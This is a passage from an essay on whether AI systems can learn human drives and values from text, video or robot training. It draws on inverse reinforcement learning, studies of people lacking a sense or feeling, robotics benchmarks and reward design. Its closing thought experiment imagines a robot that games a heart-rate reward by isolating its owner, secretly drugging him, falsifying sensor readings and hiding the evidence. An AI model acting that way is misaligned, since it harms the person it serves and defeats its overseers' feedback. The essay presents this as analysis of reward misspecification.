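An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can work out the rewards systematically. The experimenter first offers the subject choices between pairs of states to find the best state and the worst. Each remaining state is then offered against a gamble between the best and the worst, and the odds are adjusted until the subject is indifferent. The man at his desk, for example, should be indifferent between coffee for certain and a 60% chance of water with a 40% chance of nothing, which puts coffee at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Because each experiment can test many states at once, about 20 experiments would be enough to find every reward in a world of 100 states to within a hundredth of the full range.

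Few experimenters have that much control, especially over people. Amin and Singh also simulated a more limited case, where the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. With one maze, the best inference they found misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average, when the largest reward was 10.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same rewards can be enough to identify those rewards, apart from a constant. This works if the agents differ in patience or live in different environments, and the differences are of the right kind.

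Changing the man's patience can help distinguish R from R′. If his discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the trip to the kitchen is worth only 5 under R, so he stays at his desk and drinks the coffee. Under R′, setting off still earns 7 and the coffee 4, so he goes. Locking the kitchen door would also distinguish the two, provided that the 7 comes from setting off and not from arriving. He would still set off under R′, but would stay at his desk under R.

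The theorem makes the strong assumption that the observer knows how patient the two agents are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens without that knowledge, in a small simulated world with two agents. For every combination of discount factors (the measure of patience) tried, some reward function explained both agents' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

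The theorems assume that the reward function stays the same while something else changes, but a bodily drive such as thirst seems to change what a person wants. The assumption can still hold if the state includes the body's water level. A night without water then moves the person to a different state, while the rule "water is worth more when the body has less of it" stays the same. An observer who leaves the body out of the state breaks the assumption without noticing.

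Predicting behaviour in a new environment is often enough, even without finding the exact reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether data identify the reward, and shows that a learned reward can sometimes work in a new environment even when the data fail the test. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer in this way if the original environments differ from one another in a precise mathematical sense.

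Even this weaker aim can fail when people respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that watching two agents follow one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to predict how one would respond if the other changed. The polite guest drinks partly because of what the host does, so an observer who had only ever seen the host offer water might not know what the guest would do with a host who didn't.

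### Asking people what they want

The guest could also tell the observer why. Someone who says "I wasn't thirsty, but she had gone to the trouble of pouring it" gives information that even a perfect video of the meeting might not contain. People often write down their reasons, so text may be better than video for identifying drives, although it shows far less of what happened.

Answers to questions can also remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues analyse data in which people say which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. If the man were asked to compare the walk to the kitchen with drinking the water, he would choose the water if R were right and the walk if R′ were. Unlimited comparisons would determine the reward of everything that can possibly happen, but only if people's mistakes follow a particular formula, in which they are more frequent when the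 two options are closer in value. The frequency of mistakes then shows how much better one option is than another, whereas choices without mistakes would reveal only the order. Real mistakes probably don't follow the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues note that their results depend heavily on it.

People's accounts of their own motives are also less dependable than they sound. A guest who drank out of politeness may well claim to have been thirsty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values, and others in which people failed to notice their own biases. Describing a motive is also a kind of behaviour, so an observer still has to assume that people mostly know their reasons and report them honestly. That assumption seems reasonable for thirst but is more doubtful for motives such as envy, which people may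 hide even from themselves.

### Assuming that other people are like oneself

People guess why a guest is drinking by asking themselves why they would drink in the same situation and assuming that other people are similar. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people's judgements of one another's wants and failings often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about human motives that none of them learned from observation alone.

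Observers can agree on an interpretation and still be wrong, and the experiments on empathic accuracy showed that strangers are rather poor at guessing what someone is thinking. But we have good reason to expect shared assumptions about the most basic drives to be right, because everyone who has watched a guest drink also has a body that needs water. Assumptions about drives less closely tied to bodily needs are less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

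A machine could have these assumptions without the body that makes them natural. Its developers could program them in, or it could learn them from text in which people explain one another's actions. Learning them from text would still require a decision to treat people's explanations as roughly correct. That decision is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly safe one for drives such as thirst.

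Another possibility is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player called Alice who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may think she will win and want the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by letting him. Either motive would lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code and see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain carry no such labels. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as another case of the symbol grounding problem, in which the observer has to work out what somebody else's symbols mean.

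### What this means for text and video

The theorems limit what a record of behaviour can reveal, whatever its medium. They apply even to language models that don't use inverse reinforcement learning, because no way of processing a record can recover a distinction that the record doesn't contain. Adding a modality helps to identify a drive only if it captures something that depends on that drive. Recording behaviour under more conditions will often help more. Text may already have an advantage here, since people write about droughts, fasts and hangovers, and about experiments like the one by Becker and colleagues, whereas most video shows people who aren't thirsty. A system that could act on its surroundings might create the missing conditions itself.

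Motives may still be knowable. Amin and Singh can infer them from a few well-chosen experiments if they assume that the subject acts optimally, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions will be enough. They describe an early attempt in which an algorithm starts by assuming that a person is nearly rational, then learns from the person's behaviour where that assumption is wrong.

A developer cannot use prediction scores to check whether the chosen assumption is right. Suppose one machine assumes that the guest wants water, and another assumes that he wants to avoid it but always acts against his own wishes. Both predict exactly the same sips, but the first would refill his glass and the second would take it away. If he then complained, the complaint would still fit the second machine's assumption, because a man who always acts against his own wishes would complain about getting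 what he wanted.

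## What do people who lack a sense or a feeling show?

People can usually guess why a guest is drinking because they get thirsty themselves. Some people have never had a sense or feeling that almost everyone else relies on, but they have grown up hearing others talk about it. Comparing them with everyone else gives some idea of how much people can learn from language when one input is missing.

### Colour without sight

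Even young blind children understand that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it, according to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). Blind adults know that red and orange resemble each other and differ from blue and green. The paper describes a good deal of evidence like this against the philosopher John Locke, who supposed that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think the word referred to their texture.

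To find the limits of this knowledge, the researchers gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group put both in the same pile, then correlated the counts between the two groups. They also scored how easily sighted people put each feature into words, with higher scores when people used few words and agreed on them.

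| Feature | Ease of description | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people most about shape and least about colour. This suggests that they didn't learn about appearance mainly from descriptions, because colour takes only a word or two to describe, while sighted people described shape at length and inconsistently.

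Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. For example, 90% of the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, as birds do. The same reasoning led half of them to say that hippos have fur, since most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe. Colour is hard to infer this way, because polar bears, swans and sheep have little in common except being white.

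The title of a reply by Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, suggests a simpler reason, that what sighted people say is little help in learning animal colors. Another explanation, from Locke, is that blind people know shapes by touch, so "round" connects to something they have felt, whereas "white" connects only to other words. Kim and colleagues admit they can't rule this out.

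Blind people do much better with facts about colour that can be worked out by reasoning. In a study described by Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022), one blind participant wrongly thought that polar bears were black, but gave the sensible reason that black would absorb heat and keep them warm. Blind and sighted people also agree that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars.

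What colours mean to people is more relevant to values than what colours animals are. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, colour-blind men matched 12 colours with 20 emotion words in much the same way as other men. It made little difference whether they saw patches of colour or only read the names. Both results suggest that language carries many of these associations, though the second is weaker evidence because colour-blind men do see some colours.

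People blind from birth may understand "red" roughly as everyone understands an abstract word, yet still use it competently. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza and his colleagues scanned blind and sighted volunteers as they answered questions about colours and rainbows. He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people blind from birth, "red" produced responses in the same brain areas as "justice", but he called the findings far from definitive.

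### How far a text-trained model resembles a blind person

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours helps only one object in each pair serve its purpose.

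Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a second sighted group. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with both blind and sighted people's. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from colour. Sighted participants tended to mention books they owned, while blind participants reasoned about purpose, for example that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about the manual with the phrase "most I've seen", which it presumably learned from people who had seen manuals.

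The researchers also measured how much more colourful each respondent found one object in a pair than the other. GPT-4's answers correlated with blind people's at 0.60. Their correlation with sighted people's answers was 0.23, which could have been due to chance. The resemblance to blind people's answers is striking, but it rests on only 30 pairs. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues treated GPT-4 as having learned from images too.

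Evidence from blind people probably underestimates how well text-trained models can learn arbitrary facts, such as the colors of things. A blind person has to be told these facts and remember them, and only about half of the blind participants in earlier studies called bananas yellow and polar bears white. GPT-4 correctly describes axolotls as pink because it was trained on far more text than any person has read and retains more of it.

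A missing sense may also affect what people mention. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted participants, though the two groups shared much of their knowledge. Similarly, the language models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested seldom listed emotions, though they were good at rating them.

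But blindness does not remove any human drives. A blind woman who reasons that fairy-tale books must be colourful has been a bored child herself and knows what it is like to want someone's attention. Her success is good evidence that language can replace much of a missing sense for someone who already has human drives, though it provides almost no evidence about a system without them.

### Judging pain without feeling it

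People with congenital insensitivity to pain come closer to that case. In the rare hereditary form described here, the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals do not work, so they have never felt a burn or a broken bone. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well such people judge pain in others. Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, gives details of the tests, which 12 patients and a larger comparison group took:

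1. In a questionnaire, participants rated how painful various situations would be for themselves and for others, from 1 to 10. The situations ranged from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without painkillers.
2. In a test of facial expressions, they judged whether people were in pain from their faces.
3. In a set of video clips, they saw accidents such as a boxer spraining an ankle badly or a gymnast falling from a bar, and rated the pain from 1 to 10. The clips contained no cries or visible expressions of pain.

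The patients rated other people's pain in the written situations much as the comparison group did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. Their ratings of the videos were lower on average and varied more, and they found the clips less unpleasant to watch. Among the patients, but not in the comparison group, the amount of pain they saw in the faces and the accidents was closely related to their scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy.

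Patients judged a described injury normally but underestimated a filmed one, probably because descriptions use familiar categories. People often say that drilling a tooth hurts, so someone who has never felt pain can learn that it does. But nobody has told them how much a particular fall onto a particular part of the back hurts. A viewer who has been hurt can judge from memory, while a patient has to infer the pain from the speed of the fall and what people have said about similar falls.

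What the patients had learned from other people was enough for them to rate described pain well, which supports the idea that text can teach a model to predict valuations. But their ratings fell short when they watched an accident on video, even though they could see it clearly, so more pictures would not obviously have helped. Vision-language models could take a similar test, rating silent clips of accidents with the faces hidden and then written accounts of the same accidents. Lower ratings for the clips would resemble the patients' results, but could also come from poor video processing.

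Danziger and two other colleagues followed this up with brain scans in 2009. According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, patients who watched painful scenes showed normal activity in the insula and cingulate cortex, two regions that also respond when people are in pain themselves. This could mean that people can share pain without ever having felt it, or that these regions respond to anything important, in which case their activity doesn't show that anyone is sharing pain. The patients also used other frontal regions. A summary by the British Psychological Society reports that activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective rose with empathy scores, but only in the patients. Perhaps they compensated by imagining the other person's emotions.

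People can compensate in this way only if they have other feelings to draw on. The patients presumably had fear, grief and disappointment, and may have known emotional pain. A man called Paul, in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, has never felt pain and finds it hard to show empathy to people who do. As a child he lacked the drive that stops other children from injuring themselves, but he still had desires. He remembers breaking his own fingers because his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner.

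The missing feeling may not be completely absent. A contributor to the website of the International Association for the Study of Pain reports that some people with the condition have vague unpleasant sensations, which they describe in terms such as "yuck" and "weird in a bad way". These sensations seldom correspond to a clear injury.

*Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with an even larger loss, who has been unable since birth to feel touch, temperature or pain anywhere on the surface of her body. She has above-average intelligence, recognises emotions in herself and others, and gets on normally with other people. This is a problem for the theory that infants need to feel physical contact to develop normal attachments. She is also anxious about dangers she cannot feel, and the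 researchers think this anxiety protects her. It seems to have taken over part of the role of pain. No one has shown that a language model has any aversive feelings that could compensate in this way, so her normal development doesn't suggest that a model could manage without them.

### Knowing that something is wrong

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes persistent antisocial behaviour and a weak response to other people's distress. People with psychopathic traits have many motives, such as greed and ambition, but other people's suffering seems to matter less to them. Studying them can therefore help show whether someone can know moral rules without caring much about them.

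Some evidence suggests that people with psychopathic traits can still judge right from wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several and whether you would do it. Psychopathic traits made a difference only to what people said they would do. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) cites this and other work to support the view that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but have too little motivation to act on it. When they attend to emotional information, their bodies react to threats, but they do not seem to use that information in later decisions.

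Other evidence suggests that people with psychopathic traits have incomplete moral knowledge. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies that compared judgments about frightening people with judgments about injuring them. Psychopathy impaired judgments about causing fear but had little effect on those about injury. Earlier studies had mostly asked about physical harm, which may explain why many of them found normal moral reasoning.

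*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online experiment that tried to separate the two explanations. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only personal standards, people with psychopathic traits should have described society's view as accurately as anyone else. If it affected only their understanding of society's rules, the traits should have been equally related to both kinds of answer. The results suggested that both explanations were partly right.

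Caring and knowing are therefore partly separable, and people who lack a feeling, or have it only weakly, seem to make fairly specific mistakes. People who have never felt pain underestimate it when nobody in view is expressing it, and people who respond weakly to others' fear misjudge how wrong it is to frighten someone. If models followed the same pattern, they would err mostly in cases that people judge by feeling and seldom explain in writing. A high average score on moral questions could easily hide such errors.

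But psychopathy is an imperfect comparison. Many studies measure psychopathic traits on a continuous scale in ordinary volunteers, who may differ only slightly from one another. People with these traits have also felt fear and pain, even if less intensely, and can use those memories when judging what other people would say.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Brain injury can suddenly impair people's conduct while leaving their knowledge of how to behave intact. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, helps connect thoughts about outcomes with emotional responses. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested a man who had lost much of this region in an operation for a brain tumour. He had since made disastrous personal and financial decisions. Yet he could still think of sensible responses to social problems, predict their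 consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at a normal level or better.

Damage to this region can also change moral judgments. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that six patients with such damage judged most dilemmas much as other people did. But they were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. An emotional response that normally counts against such an act seems to have been weaker in them.

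These patients all grew up with the region intact, so they could have learned what they knew about morality while their feelings were normal. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had been injured before the age of 16 months. Both behaved badly and showed little guilt, as patients injured in adulthood sometimes do, but they also did poorly on tests of moral reasoning. It seems people need these emotional responses to acquire moral knowledge but can keep much of it after losing them.

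This is the most worrying result in the section for language models, because they never had a childhood with normal feelings. But it comes from two people, and their early brain damage could have disrupted much more than emotion, including the ability to learn from punishment. Models also learn differently, from explicit judgments written by millions of people, and they already rate words for moral qualities quite well. The two cases suggest how feeling helps a child learn right from wrong, but they don't show that a system that reads so many written judgments needs the same help.

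### A chimpanzee in the nursery

Researchers can also keep the surroundings the same and change the learner. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-month-old chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their infant son, Donald. They dressed, fed and cuddled the two in much the same way and gave them the same tests. Their book *The Ape and the Child* (1933) describes the results.

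Gua learned to walk upright, eat with a spoon and respond to spoken requests, and for a while she was better than Donald at many of these skills. But she never learned to speak. Donald began to copy the bark she made when she saw food.

If a human environment were enough to produce a human mind, Gua should have become more like Donald than she did. The experiment can't show that her drives made the difference, because chimpanzees also differ from children in other ways. They mature faster, which explains some of her early lead, and have much less control over their voices. Keith and Catherine Hayes later spent years teaching a home-raised chimpanzee, Viki, to say about four words, whereas Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught another, Washoe, more than a hundred signs. Children also imitate more readily than chimpanzees, as Donald's barking suggests, so he may have learned more from the same household.

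Gua's drives also partly overlapped with Donald's. She got hungry, disliked being left alone and became strongly attached to Winthrop Kellogg. A proper test would need two animals that learn in the same way but want different things, and no two species meet that condition.

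## Do robots and interactive environments supply drives or only skills?

Engineers can build two robots that learn in the same way and reward them for different things, a comparison that no two species allow. Robots also act through a body and experience the results, unlike a model that only receives pictures or recordings. If embodied training can teach AI what text leaves out about human values, some stage of that training must supply the drives. Google has published enough about one family of robots for us to look for that stage.

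### From web pages to moving joints

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into commands for a robot's motors. Google's RT-2 popularised the approach in 2023. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's latest version on 30 July. It consists of a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2, an action model that can control a whole humanoid robot, and a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself.

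Training and use go roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose model learns from text, images, sound and video. The new planner starts from Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).
2. Developers train the planner further on physical problems, such as pointing to the rim of a bowl or estimating how much of a job the robot has finished.
3. People get robots to perform tasks, usually by operating them remotely, while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the motor commands. For the previous version, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, report collecting thousands of tasks on two kinds of two-armed robot and one humanoid.
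4. The action model learns to produce the right commands from these recordings, along with text, images and video from the internet.
5. In use, the planner breaks a request into steps, the action model carries out each step, and the planner checks that it has worked before moving on.

The standard way to do step 4 is imitation. Write o for the camera images, q for the joint positions, ℓ for the instruction and a for the command that the demonstrator gave. Training adjusts the model π to make the average of

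−log π(a | o, q, ℓ)

as small as possible, which means giving a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. No term in this formula measures whether the action did anybody any good.

Google DeepMind (2026) lists the robot's joint positions, given as numbers, among the inputs to the smaller action model. They describe the robot's own body and are useful for moving an arm, but an elbow bent at 40 degrees is neither good nor bad for the robot. The same model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. An animal given a new body would have new needs, whereas the model has different arms to control and still does what its user asks.

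Physical training does add skill. When the Gemini Robotics Team used an ordinary Gemini model as the planner, bad plans or instructions spoiled 25.5% of the steps in long tasks. With a planner trained on physical problems, the figure fell to 9%. Some movements remain difficult. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces Google's results for the latest action model, which unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but succeeded in only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

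Some of these robots' behaviour looks like wanting. In one trial of the previous version, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. It changed its plan and picked the bottle up with its left hand. Persistence like this is one effect of a drive in animals. But the robot was carrying out its user's request, and it would presumably have been just as persistent if asked to empty the bag. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes such systems as organised around what the user intends.

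### Where a robot's values come from

Suppose someone asks a household robot to tidy a room where a toddler is playing near his grandmother's pill case. Putting the pill case away first would show good judgement, and the robot could have acquired that judgement in several ways.

Text is the most obvious source of a robot's apparent concern for people. Web pages contain many warnings about children and medicines, and the model learned from them before it controlled a robot arm. In a similar example from the Gemini Robotics Team, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner checks the weather forecast and includes a rain jacket, although the robot has never been uncomfortable in wet clothes.

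A robot trained by imitation tends to copy its demonstrators' habits, such as putting medicines away before toys. If they were in a hurry and left the pills until last, it will tend to copy that too, because the training formula counts either choice as correct.

Written rules are a third source. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had computers draft "constitutions" for robots, lists of rules for a model to consult, and then amend them automatically to agree better with a set of safety questions. The idea goes back to Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot runs in circles because it can't settle whether obeying orders or protecting itself matters more. Somebody has to supply the priorities between rules as well as the rules.

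Developers can also write a reward. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave a planner 200 examples, each pairing a picture with limits on what a robot could safely handle. They first trained it to list the objects in the picture, mark the ones that broke the limits and point only to the others. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise it whenever it pointed to a forbidden object. Afterwards it broke the limits less often than any of the leading models they compared it with. The penalty changed the planner's behaviour, and the researchers decided what to penalise.

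A robot's planner can even judge from a video of an attempt whether the robot did what it was told, and developers can use these judgments in training. The judgments still depend on the instruction, so a video that counts as a success for "screw in the bulb" would count as a failure for "unscrew the bulb."

### Testing a robot's judgement of danger

The ASIMOV tests measure whether models recognise physical danger. For the second version, Jindal and colleagues started with reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turned each report into a short scene and a possible action, such as telling the grandmother. Models then had to identify the most likely injury, rate its severity, and predict the effect of the action. The correct answers came from five people who answered the same questions.

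The test had 319 written scenes and 287 short computer-generated videos. A separate part had 164 pictures, each paired with a limitation of the robot's body. For example, a robot that can't lift more than 20 kilograms might have to point to the objects it can lift.

In September 2025, the best model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in over 90% of written scenes. They were worse at judging actions, where the top score was 74%. They also did worse with video than with text, with accuracy dropping by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. When given pictures, every model broke the robot's limits in more than a third of cases.

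Those models are now old. The table gives scores from the July 2026 release, as Utomo reports them on the blog of a company that sells customer-service software.

| Model | Follows safety instructions (%) | Detects people within a metre (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2 | 51.1 |

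*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) confirms that Google's new planner came first on both measures. It describes the first as a test of keeping to physical constraints, which sounds much like the 2025 picture test, but it does not call either measure part of ASIMOV. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that Google called the planner its safest robotics model on "ASIMOV2". If the picture tests are comparable, the models have improved a great deal in under a year. A robot should also be able to ask a person for help when it is unsure. The new release adds a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests whether a planner does this and whether it refuses unsafe actions. Even so, Google tells users not to rely on the planner where a malfunction could kill or injure someone.

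Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, followed safety instructions about twice as often as ER 1.6, a robotics model released in April 2026. So specialising in robots is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. ER 2 then scored higher than both, and nothing in the published account of its training indicates that it acquired needs of its own.

These tests measure how well a model predicts human valuations, since the correct answers are human judgements. Jindal and colleagues also discarded scenes on which raters disagreed too much. That makes the answers more reliable but removes cases where people value things differently, such as how much risk an elderly man should take to keep climbing his own stairs.

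### A child's eyes and a library of text

If robots learn their values mainly from text, perhaps they have simply had too little sensory experience. Yann LeCun has made the best-known argument of this kind. In a calculation he posted in 2024, he compared the training text of a large language model with what a child sees by the age of four:

- The text contains about 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
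- The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes per second. That makes about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

The child has received more than 50 times as much data as the model, although the model's training text would take a person about 170,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that a system can't reach human-level intelligence by learning from text alone.

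The exact ratio is weak evidence because it depends on the assumptions used. In talks in 2025, LeCun assumed 1 byte per second for each fibre and a larger collection of text, and the amounts of visual data and text came out roughly equal, at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. Much of what the eyes send is also repetitive, because a kitchen looks nearly the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, since a system learns how the world works by predicting one part of its input from another. This is a good reply for physics, because a robot learning how a bottle falls probably needs to see many bottles, or something like them.

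The argument is much weaker when applied to values. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they have the same drives as anyone else. The amount of data in a signal is also a poor guide to its effect on what someone wants. Suppose a sensor recorded the concentration of a child's blood at 1 byte per second. Over the same four years it would produce 57.6 million bytes, one twenty-millionth of LeCun's first estimate for the eyes. Yet that signal would predict how much the child wants water better than years of kitchen video would.

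### LeCun's hard-wired discomfort

LeCun does not claim that sight produces drives. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he sketched a machine that learns how the world works largely from watching it, and he gave it a separate part to determine what it tries to achieve. The machine chooses an action as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
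2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which the machine has learned from experience, predicts the states that would result.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number for how uncomfortable it would be.
5. The actor revises its proposal to reduce the total cost, and the machine carries out the first action.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

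IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and the machine cannot change by learning. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs, as people learn to worry about an empty fuel gauge before the car stops. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms. LeCun suggests terms for low energy and damaging forces, and perhaps social terms that would make the machine find human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

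The weight a designer gives each penalty can change a robot's choice even when its observations and predictions stay the same. Suppose a robot with a low battery can either take water upstairs to its thirsty owner or recharge. Its world model predicts a battery penalty of 4 and a penalty of 1 for the owner's discomfort if it goes upstairs, and penalties of 1 and 6 if it recharges. If the designer gives the owner's discomfort no weight, the robot compares 4 with 1 and recharges. If both penalties count equally, it compares 5 with 7 and takes the water upstairs.

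So the senses do not supply the drives even in LeCun's design, though he is a leading advocate of learning from the senses. He makes the intrinsic cost unchangeable partly so that the machine's behaviour can't drift in a bad direction, but this makes the social terms harder to design. A designer can wire a term for low energy to a battery sensor before any learning takes place, but there is no such sensor for another person's pain. The machine has to learn to recognise pain, so the designer must somehow attach a fixed cost to a concept it has not yet learned.

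### Rewards from measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that AI trained on human data is approaching the limits of what people already know. Silver and Sutton want machines to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, and they expect the next generation to do this over long periods, collecting rewards as it acts.

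Silver and Sutton object that the people who rate language models' answers seldom see what happens when somebody acts on those answers. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results, profits, energy use and measures of health. A person's report can also count as grounded if it describes a real consequence, such as how a cake tasted.

To avoid building a machine that pursues one such number forever, they propose two levels of learning. A neural network receives information about the user and the environment and combines measurements into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. At the lower level, the machine learns to maximise this reward. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that maximising its reward satisfies the user more. A small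 amount of user feedback can then guide a large amount of independent learning.

Grounded rewards are an improvement on rewarding answers that merely sound good. If a user is thirsty, for example, the reward can depend on whether they got a drink. But someone still has to choose which measurements to give the network and decide that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

### A robot that lowers its owner's heart rate

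Imagine a household robot that gets one point of reward each day for every beat per minute its owner's resting heart rate is below his usual 70. A wristband measures the rate every evening while he sits in his armchair. This is a sensible measure because resting heart rate tends to fall as people get fitter, and illness or poor sleep can raise it.

Over several months, the robot might learn that the man's heart rate is higher after late coffee, poor sleep and calls from his bank. It might detect an infection before he does. In some respects, its measurements would describe his body better than any diary could.

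It would also find that his heart rate is higher on evenings when his grandchildren have visited. The visits leave him happy and excited and the bank calls leave him worried, but the wristband registers a faster heart rate after both. A robot with only this reward has the same reason to discourage both. McDuff and Kapoor's simulated cars similarly kept a driver's predicted pulse calm by barely moving.

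The example can also include feedback, as Silver and Sutton propose. Every evening the owner rates his satisfaction from 0 to 10, and each point counts as much as a fall of two beats. The table gives invented averages for the first hundred days.

| What the robot does | Fall in reading | Satisfaction | Reward with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades him to take a daily walk | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Turns visitors and callers away | 5 | 2 | 9 |
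| Secretly puts a heart-slowing drug in his tea | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Makes the wristband read too low | 25 | 7 | 39 |

When the reward depends on heart rate alone, turning visitors away earns more reward than walking. Adding the man's feedback reverses that order, because he notices that he is lonely and complains. Feedback does nothing about the drug or the wristband, because he does not know about either. He rates those days slightly higher than days with a walk in the rain, so giving his satisfaction more weight would not help. The drug could be dangerous, especially if he has asthma, and a false reading could hide an illness.

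A real robot would have other safeguards. A model like ER 2 has learned from text that secretly drugging people is wrong, and a developer could easily forbid it in a written rule. It would be much harder to write a rule against gradually making someone's life smaller. The robot might suggest a quiet evening each time the person's grandchildren ask to visit, and no single suggestion would look harmful.

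If the man finds out about the drug and gives the robot a rating of zero, the robot could learn either that he objects to being drugged or that he objects when he finds out. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour whenever he is likely to notice, so further ratings may not show which is right. This is the same reward ambiguity found in inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot can now choose actions that hide the evidence.

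The robot in this example has been given something that works rather like a drive. It just isn't a drive to look after him.

### Byrnes's objection

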